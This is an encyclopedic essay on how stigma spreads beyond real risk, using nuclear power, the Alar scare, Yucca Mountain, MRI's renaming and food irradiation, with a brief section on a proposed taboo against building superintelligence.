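# Overbroad technology stigma: nuclear power, genetically modified crops and the proposed taboo on superintelligence

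## What is technology stigma, and when is it overbroad?

Technology stigma is a mark that leads people to shun a technology or its products, beyond any case-by-case judgement of the risk. Most technologies have uses besides the one that frightens people. Fission bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, and the power industry built on the same physics has since faced decades of public fear, cancelled projects and early closures. Genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genomes scientists alter by genetic engineering, met boycotts and bans in many countries, although developers designed some of them to save lives.

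Artificial intelligence may be the next technology to face stigma. Some researchers and campaigners want a taboo on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. It is unclear whether such a taboo would affect only superintelligence or also turn people against AI that helps doctors read scans. The answer depends partly on how much of the damage to nuclear power and GM crops came from fear, since both technologies also had other problems, such as cost. The legal scholar Mandel (2005) counted the fights over nuclear power and GM products among the most politically volatile of the time, and argued that such conflicts waste resources and hold back useful technology. That criticism is fair only where the conflict wasn't also restraining something dangerous.

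### From branded bodies to reactors

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman traced the word to signs that the Greeks cut or burnt into the body to show that someone was a slave, a criminal or a traitor. He defined the modern kind as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting", but added that stigma lies in the relation between an attribute and a stereotype, because the same attribute can discredit one person and suit another. For example, he quotes a professional criminal who looked over his shoulder before going into a public library, in case anyone he knew was watching, though a middle-class boy would go in without a thought.

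Goffman also noticed that people infer many flaws from one. They shout at a blind man as if he were deaf, or try to lift him as if he couldn't walk. The stigma turns others away from him and breaks "the claim that his other attributes have on us". Similarly, when a food or a source of electricity is stigmatised, its benefits stop counting in its favour. Even correcting the flaw does not remove the stigma. Someone who corrects a blemish often becomes a person with a record of having corrected one, and a redesigned reactor is in roughly the same position.

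The analogy is limited because stigma can wrong a person but not a reactor, so a technology's stigma has to be judged by what it does to people. Even stigma against people may sometimes be warranted, a possibility Carter (2026) considers in *Relational Egalitarianism and Warranted Stigma*. The decision scientist Howard Kunreuther and the psychologist Paul Slovic write in *Coping with Stigma* (1999) that restaurants with lax safeguards against bacteria deserve their stigma, and that the lost custom may deter others. But some effects of a technology's stigma are ugly. After radioactive caesium chloride contaminated children in Goiânia, Brazil, hotels in other parts of the country refused guests from the city, people stoned cars that came from there, and airline pilots would not fly with its residents on board, as Slovic, Flynn and Gregory recount in *Stigma Happens* (1994).

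Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Paul Slovic had by then begun to treat technologies, places and products as things that could bear a stigma of their own. Their article "Technological Stigma", which *American Scientist* published in 1995, lists the features that the marked ones tend to share:

- The hazard behind the stigma is one that people dread and did not choose to face.
- Its burdens fall unevenly, for instance on children, or on one town that stores the waste of a whole state.
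- Nobody knows how large the damage could become or how long it would last.
- An event has upset people's sense of what is right or natural, as crude oil on a clean beach does.
- People have come to doubt whoever manages the hazard, and suspect conflicts of interest or slack controls.

Very few of the features on this list concern how many people a technology is likely to kill, and a small hazard can have all of them. The features are also typical of stigmatized technologies, not required for stigma. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) observe in *The social amplification of risk framework* that even fairly benign technologies, such as wind and solar sites, can acquire negative images.

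### Caution, rules and taboos

If stigma goes "beyond" a judgement of risk, there has to be some baseline for it to go beyond. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Coping with Stigma*, a longer conference draft of the same paper, proposed one. Take a product that would sell for a price B if it carried no risk. Give it a probability p of causing an illness that costs the user L. A buyer who weighs the risk coolly should pay

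S = B − pL.

If the market price V falls below S, the difference S − V measures the stigma. Suppose a product would sell for $100 if it were riskless, but it has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 of harm. The risk justifies a $5 discount, so S is $95. If the product sells for $60, the stigma is $35.

Perrier is close to a pure case of stigma. In 1990 the company withdrew all its bottled water worldwide after traces of benzene, a carcinogen, were found in some bottles. The US Food and Drug Administration judged the health risk to be nil, so pL was about zero, but Perrier lost half its share of the American market for imported mineral water within a year. By the formula, nearly all of that loss is stigma, though some of it presumably happened because stores had no Perrier to sell.

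Kunreuther and Slovic assume that buyers are risk-neutral, and they note that a risk-averse person would pay less than S without stigmatising anything. A larger problem is that the formula depends on p, and people may disagree about its value. If buyers in the example believe that the chance of illness is 8 percent, they should pay $60, and the disagreement about p accounts for the whole $35 of "stigma".

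Unlike stigma, a law has an author and a text that names what it covers. It can set a threshold, and it lapses when a legislature repeals it. In practice, stigma and regulation reinforce each other. In the 1970s, when companies wanted to build a liquefied natural gas terminal at Oxnard, California, opponents circulated maps of where a cloud of exploding vapour might drift, without the probabilities. Any resident could find their own house under the cloud on at least one map. The state legislature then rewrote the siting rules so that Oxnard no longer qualified. According to Kunreuther and Slovic, the federal regulator had put the odds of one such scenario, with 130,000 dead, at one in a number more than fifty digits long. Fear may have led the legislature to change the rules, but the residents also had some reason to distrust the people who produced that figure, because no model of an industrial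 plant can support it.

A taboo is a prohibition that people feel as a moral limit and do not reconsider each time someone weighs benefits and drawbacks. The best-studied example in this field is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) argued that a moral norm, along with some luck, helps explain why no state has used one in war since 1945, and that the usual explanation, deterrence through fear of retaliation, is wrong or incomplete. She defines a taboo as "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition" (quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*) and links this one to widespread revulsion. The use of nuclear weapons is now almost unthinkable, although in 1945 people assumed that armies would use them like any others. Tannenwald credits self-interest as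 well as morality for the change, in remarks that appear in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Does the Taboo Against the Use of Nuclear Weapons Only Increase Their Allure?*

The nuclear taboo prohibits the use of nuclear weapons, as Tannenwald told SGI Quarterly. Several states own them without breaking it, and running a power station comes nowhere close to doing so. Stigma has no such clear limit. The revulsion that sustains the taboo may spread to anything resembling a bomb, so a narrow prohibition can still feed a broad stigma. Whether the nuclear taboo did so is an empirical question.

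### A test for overbreadth

An overbroad stigma covers uses which lack the hazard that gave rise to it, or which do more good than harm. Four questions turn this into something one can check:

1. **The original hazard.** What harm set off the stigma, and by what mechanism does it come about?
2. **The uses that carry it.** In which uses can that mechanism operate?
3. **The uses the stigma reaches.** What do people in fact avoid, ban or refuse to fund?
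4. **The net benefit lost in the gap.** For the uses that people shun without good reason, how much better off would they have been than with whatever they chose instead?

An invented case shows how the answers fit together. A glue called Tavrene gives off a poisonous gas when it gets hot. Saucepan makers attach handles with it, and the fumes kill 20 cooks a year. Shoemakers also use the glue, and surgeons close wounds with Tavrene patches. Neither shoes nor wounds ever get hot enough to release the gas. Each year the patches save 50 patients who would have died of infection if they had been given stitches, while allergic reactions to the glue kill 2. When the saucepan deaths reach the news, cooks throw out their pans, shoppers avoid the shoes, and three quarters of surgical patients refuse the patches.

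The hazard is gas from heated glue, and only the saucepans carry it. The stigma is overbroad because it also covers the shoes and the patches. Shoemakers switch to another glue that works as well, so they lose almost nothing. Nearly all the harm comes from the stigma on the patches, which saved a net 48 lives a year. Three quarters of patients now refuse them, so 36 of those lives are lost each year.

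An overbroad stigma can still be better than no reaction. Here the stigma saves the 20 cooks but loses 36 patients, so it causes 16 more deaths a year than no reaction would have. If only a quarter of patients had refused, the loss would have been 12, and the stigma would have led to eight fewer deaths a year than no reaction, despite being overbroad. A ban on heated uses alone, if everyone had understood it, would have been better than either the stigma or no reaction.

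The fourth question is hard to answer because it requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. If insurers had already been refusing to pay for the patches, some of the 36 deaths should be attributed to the insurers. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory faced a similar problem when a critic doubted that a planned nuclear-waste repository in Nevada would hurt the local economy, pointing out that Las Vegas kept growing. They replied that growth proves nothing without a careful comparison with how the city would have done had nobody proposed the repository. Anyone who blames stigma for a technology's failure needs to make the same kind of comparison, because a cancelled power station is not by itself proof of stigma.

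### Why the charge needs evidence

People who avoid all wild mushrooms avoid many harmless ones, but few people would call them irrational, because they can't tell which ones are poisonous and a mistake could kill them.

To put numbers on this reasoning, suppose a safe jar of food is worth $10 to a shopper, a poisoned jar does $10,000 of harm, and the jars look identical. Buying makes sense only if fewer than about one jar in a thousand is poisoned. If one in 500 is poisoned, the shopper should avoid every jar, although 499 of every 500 are safe. Now suppose a reliable test for poison costs $1 a jar. A shopper who tests each jar and eats only the safe ones comes out about $9 ahead per jar on average. Blanket avoidance no longer makes sense because the shopper can cheaply tell the jars apart, even though the poison is as common and as harmful as before.

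So before calling a stigma that covers safe uses a mistake, one has to show that people could have separated the safe uses from the dangerous ones without too much expense or effort, and that they had reason to trust whoever did the separating. Trust is easy to overlook, but a test run by the company that sold the poisoned jars is worth much less than $9, because people have little reason to believe the result.

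People sometimes have to decide whether to avoid a product before there is enough evidence to judge its risk. After press reports in the autumn of 1995 that British beef might cause a fatal brain disease, beef consumption in the United Kingdom fell 20 percent by Christmas, and some 1.4 million households stopped buying it. In 1999, Kunreuther and Slovic declined to say whether this was an overreaction. If shunning beef had prevented an epidemic, it might count as a public health miracle, but if the meat had been safe, the response was "wildly exaggerated and destructive". The disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, went on to kill fewer than 200 people in Britain. That toll doesn't fully settle whether the public overreacted, because the government had kept the riskiest tissue out of food and farmers had destroyed huge numbers of cattle, which may have prevented deaths.

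A deeper objection to this exercise is one that critics have raised against research on how societies amplify risk. Kasperson and colleagues report the criticism that this research takes the experts' view of a hazard as correct and treats the public's as a distortion. Slovic and colleagues share some of this concern. They warned that attempts to deal with nuclear waste would fail as long as officials saw public fear as an irrational obstacle, and they objected to putting the burden of proof on the people who might suffer the losses. The objection applies strongly to anyone who assumes from the start that the public is wrong, but less to the test itself. The test's second question does need expert knowledge, because it depends on facts that hold whatever anyone believes, such as whether the glue gets hot in a shoe and at what rate patients who refuse the patches die. Where experts are divided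 or have an interest in the answer, a finding of overbreadth should be weaker.

### The proposed taboo on superintelligence

People who want a taboo on superintelligence fear that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and some of them hope that building it will become as unthinkable as using a nuclear weapon. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The four questions are harder to answer here than for glue. The hazard is in the future, and people dispute which uses carry it, because the general-purpose AI models people already rely on come from the same companies as the systems critics fear, and from much the same methods. Those who worry about an overbroad stigma point to the medicines and discoveries that people would forgo. Others reply that the public can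 tell a chatbot from a superintelligence, or that losing some useful AI is worth it for a lower risk of extinction. As in the example of the jars, a great enough harm justifies giving up many good things, but only while nobody has a reliable way to tell them from the harmful ones.

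## How does fear of one hazard spread to other things?

Stigmatised technologies tend to share features, above all dread, that psychologists had already found by asking people to rate hazards. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews that research, known as the psychometric paradigm because it treats attitudes to risk as measurable with rating scales. The ratings help explain why some hazards frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest. How the fear spreads to other things is less certain, and there is least evidence on how much money it costs a town or an industry.

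### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues gave people a list of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, pesticides and nuclear power. College students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and experts on risk judged how risky each was. They also rated each on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether scientists understand it.

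Many of these ratings rose and fell together. If people called a hazard catastrophic, they usually also called it dreaded, deadly and hard to control. If it seemed new, it usually also seemed poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds such clusters and replaces each with a single score. Two scores captured most of the differences between hazards, and Slovic called them "dread risk" and "unknown risk". On a map with one score on each axis, bicycles are low on both, while nuclear power, which scored at or near the worst end of all nine scales, is towards the corner where both are high.

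Experts and lay people rated these qualities similarly but disagreed about the overall risk. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgements followed estimated deaths per year, and the public's followed dread much more closely. Showing people a low death count may therefore change few minds, since most of them weren't judging by deaths.

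These findings have held up well. A repeat of the survey in 1987 gave similar results, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two dimensions in 2016, nearly four decades after the first study. Even with these replications, the correlation between dread and judged risk doesn't prove that dread produced the judgement, because someone who thinks a reactor is likely to kill them has good reason to dread it. The analyses also rely mostly on average ratings, which hide large differences between individuals.

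How much an accident alarms the public depends partly on how well people think they understand the technology. A train crash can kill dozens of people and cause little public alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause much more, because people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) calls this kind of warning an event's "signal value". Its main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation released probably killed nobody, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter rules for the whole nuclear industry and more public opposition to it.

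Treating an accident as a signal can be sound reasoning. Suppose engineers say that a reactor will have a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation. A resident thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they are right, and a 10 percent chance that the real figure is once in 500 years. The country's reactors then run for a combined 500 years, and one has a serious accident. The chance of that was about 5 percent if the engineers were right and 63 percent if they were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the resident should now think it 59 percent likely that the engineers were wrong, even if the accident hurt no one. One more train crash would barely change anyone's estimate of the risk from railways, because the rate is already well known from thousands of past crashes.

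An accident justifies worry only about things that share its cause. A faulty valve is evidence about other reactors with the same valve, and a careless regulator is evidence about everything that regulator oversees. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that Three Mile Island had made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering. The accident could support that worry only if all these industries shared a weakness, such as overconfident safety engineers.

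### The affect heuristic

Fear can also spread without any reasoning about causes. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging risks and benefits by how good or bad a thing feels. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, used it to explain why people who think a technology is riskier also think it is less useful, even though risks and benefits probably tend to go together in the world, because societies seldom put up with something that is both dangerous and useless. People's judgements would follow this pattern if they came from one overall feeling about the technology.

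Their first experiment tested this by hurrying people, on the theory that people rely more on feeling when they are short of time. They asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, and gave about half of them roughly five seconds per rating. For the average item, the correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −0.12 among students who could take their time and −0.37 among those who were hurried. For nuclear power plants, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.30, although with so few students neither is clearly different from zero.

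The second experiment is more relevant to stigma. Students at the University of Oregon read short passages, each describing only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage hadn't mentioned any benefits.

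The effect was less dependable than the averages suggest. The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 23 percent, and did not change in the rest. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with larger samples in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. News of high risk again made a technology seem less useful, but news of low benefit did not make it seem riskier. In the original experiment, news of low benefit did not make nuclear power or food preservatives seem riskier either.

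So a frightening story can make people think less of a technology's benefits, which is how a stigmatised product's benefits stop counting in its favour. But these experiments all concern two judgements about the same technology. Fear can spread to a second technology only if people connect the two, and one such connection is physical contact. Kunreuther and Slovic cite anthropologists who found that people in many cultures believe things that have touched continue to influence each other. They also describe a patient who could no longer swallow any pills after somebody poisoned Tylenol capsules with cyanide in 1982, and whose treatment had to work up gradually to a vitamin pill.

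Many people think about carcinogens in a similar way. In surveys that Kunreuther and Slovic cite, at least 70 percent of the public thought that even brief contact with a carcinogen was likely to lead to cancer. Toxicologists hold that harm depends on the dose, so a trace may do none. In New Jersey, 85 percent of residents said they would not drink water containing even a tiny amount of a carcinogen. That answer is weaker evidence of a mistaken belief, since a person who can easily get other water loses little by refusing.

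### Social amplification and the Alar scare

These habits of mind are individual, but a scare involves millions of people, most of whom have never encountered the hazard. Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes do enormous social and economic damage. They compared society to a communications network. News of a hazard passes through "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, campaign groups, journalists and friends, and each can strengthen the signal, weaken it, or change what it is about. Kasperson and colleagues call this process the social amplification of risk and divide it into two stages.

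The first stage is the flow of information. A risk can seem larger because of how much coverage there is, how openly experts disagree, how dramatic the story is, and what images its words bring to mind. In the second stage, people rely on mental shortcuts, take cues from the groups they belong to, read the event as a signal of worse to come, and begin to avoid whatever now carries the stigma. Their avoidance has consequences such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, which become news and start the process again. The paper compares this to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The first ripple reaches the victims, the next reaches the company responsible, and later ones may reach its whole industry or similar industries.

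The scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to regulate their growth, went through all of these steps in 1989. It began without an accident, after studies in which animals given Alar developed cancer. Critics doubted the studies because the doses were large enough to be poisonous in themselves, and no study of human populations had linked Alar to cancer. To estimate the danger to people, risk assessors drew a straight line from those large doses down to the tiny ones in food, and assumed that no dose was entirely safe. They make this assumption to avoid underestimating a risk, but it means that they predict some cancers from even a trace of a chemical. An estimate of one case per 100,000 people becomes ten predicted cases in a population of a million, even if the true number is zero.

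The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, brought the matter to CBS, whose programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that Alar could cause cancer in children. The dramatic story linked apples with childhood cancer, a connection most people would never have made. Millions of people stopped buying apples and apple products. Kunreuther and Slovic report that the wholesale price of apples fell by about a third between 1989 and 1990. Growers' revenues fell by more than $100 million nationwide, or roughly 10 percent, and many growers lost their farms. The losses would probably have been larger if growers had not quickly stopped using Alar.

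Apple prices also depend on the size of the harvest, and neither figure separates that effect from the effect of the scare, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the scare caused. The fear had some basis, since the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced weeks before the broadcast that it meant to ban Alar on food, and it continued to class the chemical as a probable human carcinogen. The fear most clearly went too far when shoppers avoided apples that nobody had sprayed. But shoppers couldn't identify those apples by looking, so avoiding all apples was an easy precaution for parents, even though it was ruinous for growers who had never used Alar.

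Sometimes people also avoid products from competitors who have nothing to do with the problem. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, French cheesemakers were at first delighted, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, then fell by more than 25 percent.

Stations can also make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues mention radon in houses, smoking, and driving without a seat belt, all of which kill many people but worried the public relatively little. Because the same stations can make a risk seem larger or smaller, the framework can predict the public's reaction only if one knows in advance which they will do. Kasperson and colleagues called their proposal "a fledgling conceptual framework", and they left open whether a full theory could ever predict this. The framework describes the Alar scare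 well after the fact, but nobody could have used it in 1988 to predict a scare about apples.

### What people think of when they hear "nuclear waste"

In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, the only candidate site for a national repository of high-level nuclear waste. Nevadans feared that the repository would hurt tourism. In the most ambitious attempt at a forecast, researchers tried to find out whether it could stigmatise the state.

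The researchers first asked people directly whether an underground nuclear waste repository 100 miles away would make a place less desirable. The share who said it would ranged from 41 percent for attending a convention to 73 percent for raising a family. The researchers distrusted these answers because people are poor judges of what they will do years later in a situation they have never faced, so they turned to word association. Slovic, Flynn and Layman's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* describes four surveys in which 3,334 people named the first things that came to mind when they thought of such a repository, giving exactly 10,000 associations.

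More than half of these associations were about harm, such as danger and death, or simply expressed dislike. "Dangerous" came up 539 times and "safe" 37 times. Another 232 associations concerned war, weapons or the military, an early hint that nuclear weapons affect how people see civilian nuclear technology. Almost nobody mentioned electricity. The answers hardly varied with age, income, education or politics. In Nevada, people also rated their own associations, and more than 90 percent of those who rated their first one very negative said they would vote against the repository.

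Some of this hostility was more than a gut reaction. The Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, also ran the country's nuclear weapons plants, which had leaked so much waste that cleanup was expected to cost more than $150 billion. In a national survey, 68 percent of people did not trust the department to disclose accidents promptly and fully. A person could dislike the repository because of that record without misjudging the geology.

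In *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*, Slovic, Layman and colleagues tested whether such images change what people do. They asked roughly 800 residents of Phoenix, Arizona, for up to six associations with each of four cities or four states. Respondents rated each association from −2 to +2, and the researchers added up each person's ratings for each place. One person's associations with San Diego, including "good beaches" and a zoo, totalled +10, while the same person's associations with Los Angeles, including "smoggy" and "crowded", totalled −9. The totals identified people's favourite city for a holiday 55 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. They were nearly as accurate for about 400 business executives choosing where to open a branch.

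About 16 to 18 months later, the researchers interviewed about 260 of the Phoenix residents again and asked where they had been on holiday. People with the worst image of a state had about a 7 percent chance of having gone there, compared with about 61 percent for those with the best. These answers concern real behaviour, although it is unsurprising that people visit places they like.

The argument was weakest in linking nuclear waste to Nevada, because the repository barely figured in people's images of the state. Of more than 1,500 images of Las Vegas, only two concerned nuclear waste or weapons tests. About a tenth of the people asked about Nevada gave a nuclear image, mostly because they knew that the government tested nuclear weapons there. Of those people, 49 percent ranked Nevada last of the four states for a holiday, compared with 27 percent of everyone else. But only 39 people gave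 a nuclear image, and some of them may have thought of bombs because they already saw Nevada as an empty desert.

### The dispute over economic losses

In 1994 William Metz of Argonne National Laboratory attacked this research in *Potential negative impacts of nuclear activities on local economies*. He argued that predictions of economic loss rested on what people said in surveys, and that people's behavior near nuclear sites did not support them. People told interviewers that they wanted to live far from a reactor, yet 80 percent of the population of the contiguous United States lived within 100 miles of one. Both sides had sponsors with a stake in the answer. Argonne is a Department of Energy laboratory. Nevada's Agency for Nuclear Projects published *What comes to mind when you hear the words "Nuclear waste repository"?* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn 1990), which first reported the 10,000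 images, while the state was fighting the repository in court.

Slovic and colleagues replied that their main study had not relied on stated intentions, that they had designed the image method to avoid relying on them, and that they had never forecast a specific loss. They also rejected the idea that people reveal their preferences by where they live, since millions live in polluted cities with a lot of crime and nobody concludes that they like pollution and crime. They accused Metz of misreading the surveys. He had written that people would refuse to attend a convention within 100 miles of a reactor, but only about 3 percent had said they would refuse. For a waste repository, 23 percent had said so.

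The reply is right about what the Nevada studies had done but less convincing about whether losses would follow. The theory predicted losses only after events that would put the repository in the news, such as accidents or leaks, and the repository did not exist. So nothing Metz might have observed in 1994, including a booming Las Vegas, could count against the theory.

Later research on house prices mostly favours Metz. *The Effect of Decisions About Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage on Residential Property Values* (Metz and Clark, 1997) studied 1,165 house sales within 15 miles of two Californian nuclear plants between 1990 and 1994, as news emerged that spent fuel would or might stay at the plants in dry casks. It used a hedonic model, which estimates how much each feature of a house, such as its bedrooms or its distance from a motorway, adds to the price. It found no significant fall in prices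 as a result of the news. By contrast, most residents near three plants in Illinois and Michigan had expected home values to drop when surveyed about storing waste, and those who did expected an average fall of 25 percent.

Jobs and taxes from the plant may have supported house prices near Diablo Canyon, which employed about 1,800 people. They are unlikely to explain prices near the other plant, Rancho Seco, which had closed, employed fewer than 150 people and paid no property tax. Prices seem to have held up even around Three Mile Island. About 144,000 people fled the area after the accident, but two studies that Metz and Clark review found no fall in prices in the months that followed.

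There are reasons not to extend this result to Yucca Mountain. People who are very afraid of reactors may never have moved near one, so the buyers in these studies were probably less fearful than average. Adding casks to a familiar plant is also a smaller change than bringing the country's waste to a new site. In South Carolina, Gawande and Jenkins-Smith studied house sales along a railway that carried spent nuclear fuel. In the most urban county, homes on the route lost about 3 percent of their value relative to homes five miles away, far less than the 25 percent that worried residents had predicted.

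Evidence on tourism is scarcer. The nearest case is Goiânia, where a caesium accident in 1987 killed four people. Hotel occupancy in the region fell by 60 percent for about six weeks, and the prices of clothes and other goods made there fell by 40 percent for a month or more, although none of the goods were shown to be contaminated. The accident was the kind of event that the theory says triggers stigma, and the losses were steep but short. The theory never got an equivalent test in Nevada, because Congress stopped funding Yucca Mountain in 2011, before any waste had arrived.

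## Can a shared word carry the stigma?

The words "nuclear waste repository" made some people surveyed for the Nevada research think of war and bombs. A waste repository is radioactive, and it is less clear whether the word "nuclear" can also frighten people away from something that isn't. The standard example is magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the hospital scan that doctors first called nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). According to the usual story, hospitals dropped "nuclear" because it scared patients, and the scan then became routine.

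If words have that much power, other technologies with alarming names should do badly. Food irradiation has mostly done badly, but nuclear medicine hasn't, even though it puts radioactive material into patients' bodies.

### The nucleus in an MRI scan

These nuclei belong to hydrogen atoms, most of them in the body's water and fat. Each behaves like a tiny magnet. The scanner's main magnet lines up slightly more of them with its field than against it, and a pulse of radio waves tips them out of line. As they settle back, they give off a faint radio signal. In *From Numbers to Pictures*, the sociologist Kelly Joyce (2006) compares this to a tuning fork that starts to hum when someone strikes another fork of the same pitch. Nuclei settle at different speeds in different tissues. Extra magnetic fields that vary across the body let a computer work out where each signal came from and build a picture.

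The "pitch" depends on the strength of the magnet:

f = γB,

where B is the magnetic field and γ, for hydrogen, is about 42.6 million cycles per second per tesla. In a common 1.5-tesla scanner, f is about 64 million cycles per second, a little below the FM radio band. A single packet of radio energy at that frequency carries about 0.00000026 electronvolts. Knocking an electron off a molecule, as X-rays do, takes roughly 10 electronvolts, or nearly 40 million times as much.

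In radioactive decay, by contrast, an unstable nucleus changes into another kind or state and gives off particles or rays that can damage DNA. The hydrogen nuclei in a scanner are stable, and the scan leaves them as they were. So "nuclear" was accurate, but to most people it suggested a hazard the scan didn't have.

### Who wanted the word gone?

Joyce, who later wrote the MRI book *Magnetic Appeal*, tells the usual story in full. NMR imaging reached American hospitals in the early 1980s, soon after Three Mile Island and at the height of the campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons. She reports that prospective patients and people who lived near hospitals distrusted assurances that the machines were safe, so doctors and hospital administrators promoted the name MRI. John Mallard, a physicist who led an early research team in Aberdeen, told her, "Nuclear was associated with bombs and wars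 and God knows what."

This is good evidence of what the developers believed, but weaker evidence about patients. Joyce interviewed four of the scanner's developers in 2000, almost two decades after the event, and she reports no patient survey or count of people who refused a scan. Some European doctors and scientists told her that the change was "American silliness".

A rival account is that radiologists wanted to keep the machines away from departments of nuclear medicine, which had an obvious claim to anything called nuclear magnetic resonance. The two specialties did compete over the scanners. Early models printed out numbers as well as pictures, and specialists in nuclear medicine thought they were better equipped to interpret them. Paul Lauterbur, who shared a Nobel Prize for helping to develop MRI, recalled them saying that radiologists "just looked at fuzzy pictures". MacIntyre (1985),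 in *The Relationship of Nuclear Magnetic Resonance to Nuclear Medicine*, argued that the two fields shared much more than the word "nuclear". He reported a survey of hospitals that trained nuclear medicine doctors. About 45 percent of those that replied already had a scanner, and nuclear medicine staff often helped with the work, but their departments ran very few of the machines.

Radiologists also seem to have led the renaming. An early medical review, *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance*, attributes the shorter term to the American College of Radiology, but keeps the old one out of respect for the field's founders. In UCSF's *Alexander Margulis Reflects on Global – and Local – Accomplishments*, the former head of radiology at the University of California, San Francisco, says he gave the method its current name, but doesn't say why. FONAR, the company of the MRI pioneer Raymond Damadian, says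 doctors wanted to avoid the radioactive connotations of "nuclear" and radiologists wanted to add "imaging". FONAR is not neutral about this history, since it has long argued that Damadian deserves the credit for MRI.

None of these accounts quotes a radiologist who wanted a new name to keep nuclear medicine out. According to Joyce, radiology departments won the machines for other reasons, including a strong professional lobby and long experience reading images. Most likely, doctors feared that the old name would frighten patients, and radiologists had an extra reason to like the new one because it described their own work.

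Nobody knows how many patients the old name would have put off, because the new one spread worldwide and few hospitals kept the old one for comparison. *MRIs and the Perception of Risk* calls the renaming the most important safety decision about MRI and notes that use of the scans has flourished since. Their use would probably have flourished anyway, since MRI shows soft tissue in great detail without X-rays. The new name also didn't end the confusion about radiation. A 2026 opinion piece in InSight+, an Australian medical magazine, says MRI patients still often bring up radiation, and attributes this to job titles such as "radiographer" and department door signs that say "X-ray".

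### Irradiated food and its label

Food irradiation, unlike MRI, uses the kind of radiation people fear. A conveyor belt carries packed food past a source of gamma rays or X-rays, or through a beam of electrons. The radiation breaks the DNA of bacteria, parasites and insects, partly by hitting it directly and partly by splitting water into fragments that attack it. The organisms then die or can't reproduce. Many viruses and bacterial spores survive ordinary doses, and any toxins bacteria have already made stay in the food.

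Irradiated food doesn't become radioactive, any more than a suitcase does in an airport X-ray machine. Radiation has to change a stable atom's nucleus to make it radioactive. Cobalt-60, a common source, never touches the food, and its gamma rays carry at most 1.33 million electronvolts. Knocking a neutron out of the usual forms of carbon, nitrogen or oxygen takes more than 10 million. Regulators cap the energy of X-ray and electron machines to keep them from making food radioactive.

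Irradiation causes some chemical changes, and critics have questioned whether irradiated products are safe. According to a report from the National Mango Board (2022), whose industry uses irradiation to deal with fruit flies, the bodies that recognise the process include the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. More than 60 countries allow it.

Hospitals were free to rename a scan, but food companies need the government's permission to drop the word "irradiated". Since 1986 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required irradiated food in shops to carry the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation". The label must also show the Radura, a symbol, usually green, of a stylised plant inside a partly broken circle. The rule doesn't apply to restaurant food or to food that merely contains an irradiated ingredient, such as a spice. The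 European Union requires labels to disclose even irradiated ingredients.

Supporters of food irradiation have pushed for gentler terms such as "cold pasteurization", arguing that irradiation does for meat what heat does for milk. The FDA tried such terms on focus groups in 2001, and most participants found them misleading because they seemed to hide that the food was irradiated. In 2002 Congress told the FDA to look at alternative terms. In 2007 the agency proposed allowing "pasteurized" in some cases, but it never completed the rule.

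Food irradiation has remained a niche process in most of the West. American companies use it on many spices and some imported fruit, but on very little meat. The European Union irradiates only a few thousand tonnes of food a year, far less than China, and frogs' legs have lately been the largest item.

The label may be one reason companies irradiate so little meat, but irradiation also costs money, and companies can often kill microbes with steam or keep them out with better hygiene. Companies may also overestimate the public's resistance. In a US government survey from around 2000, about half of adults were willing to buy irradiated ground beef or chicken, and about a quarter would pay extra for it. Even if some of them would not buy it in a shop, that is a much larger market than irradiated meat has ever had.

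### What changes buyers' minds

Auctions address the gap between what people say and what they do by making them bid real money. In *Consumer Preferences for Food Irradiation*, Fox, Hayes and Shogren (2002) auctioned a pork sandwich irradiated to control *Trichinella*, a parasitic worm. A favourable description of irradiation made people willing to pay more, and an unfavourable one made them willing to pay less. When people read both, they were willing to pay less than before, even though the unfavourable description was unscientific and its source was identified as a consumer advocacy group. A companion paper, *Experts and activists* (Hayes, Fox and Shogren, 2002), called the result surprising.

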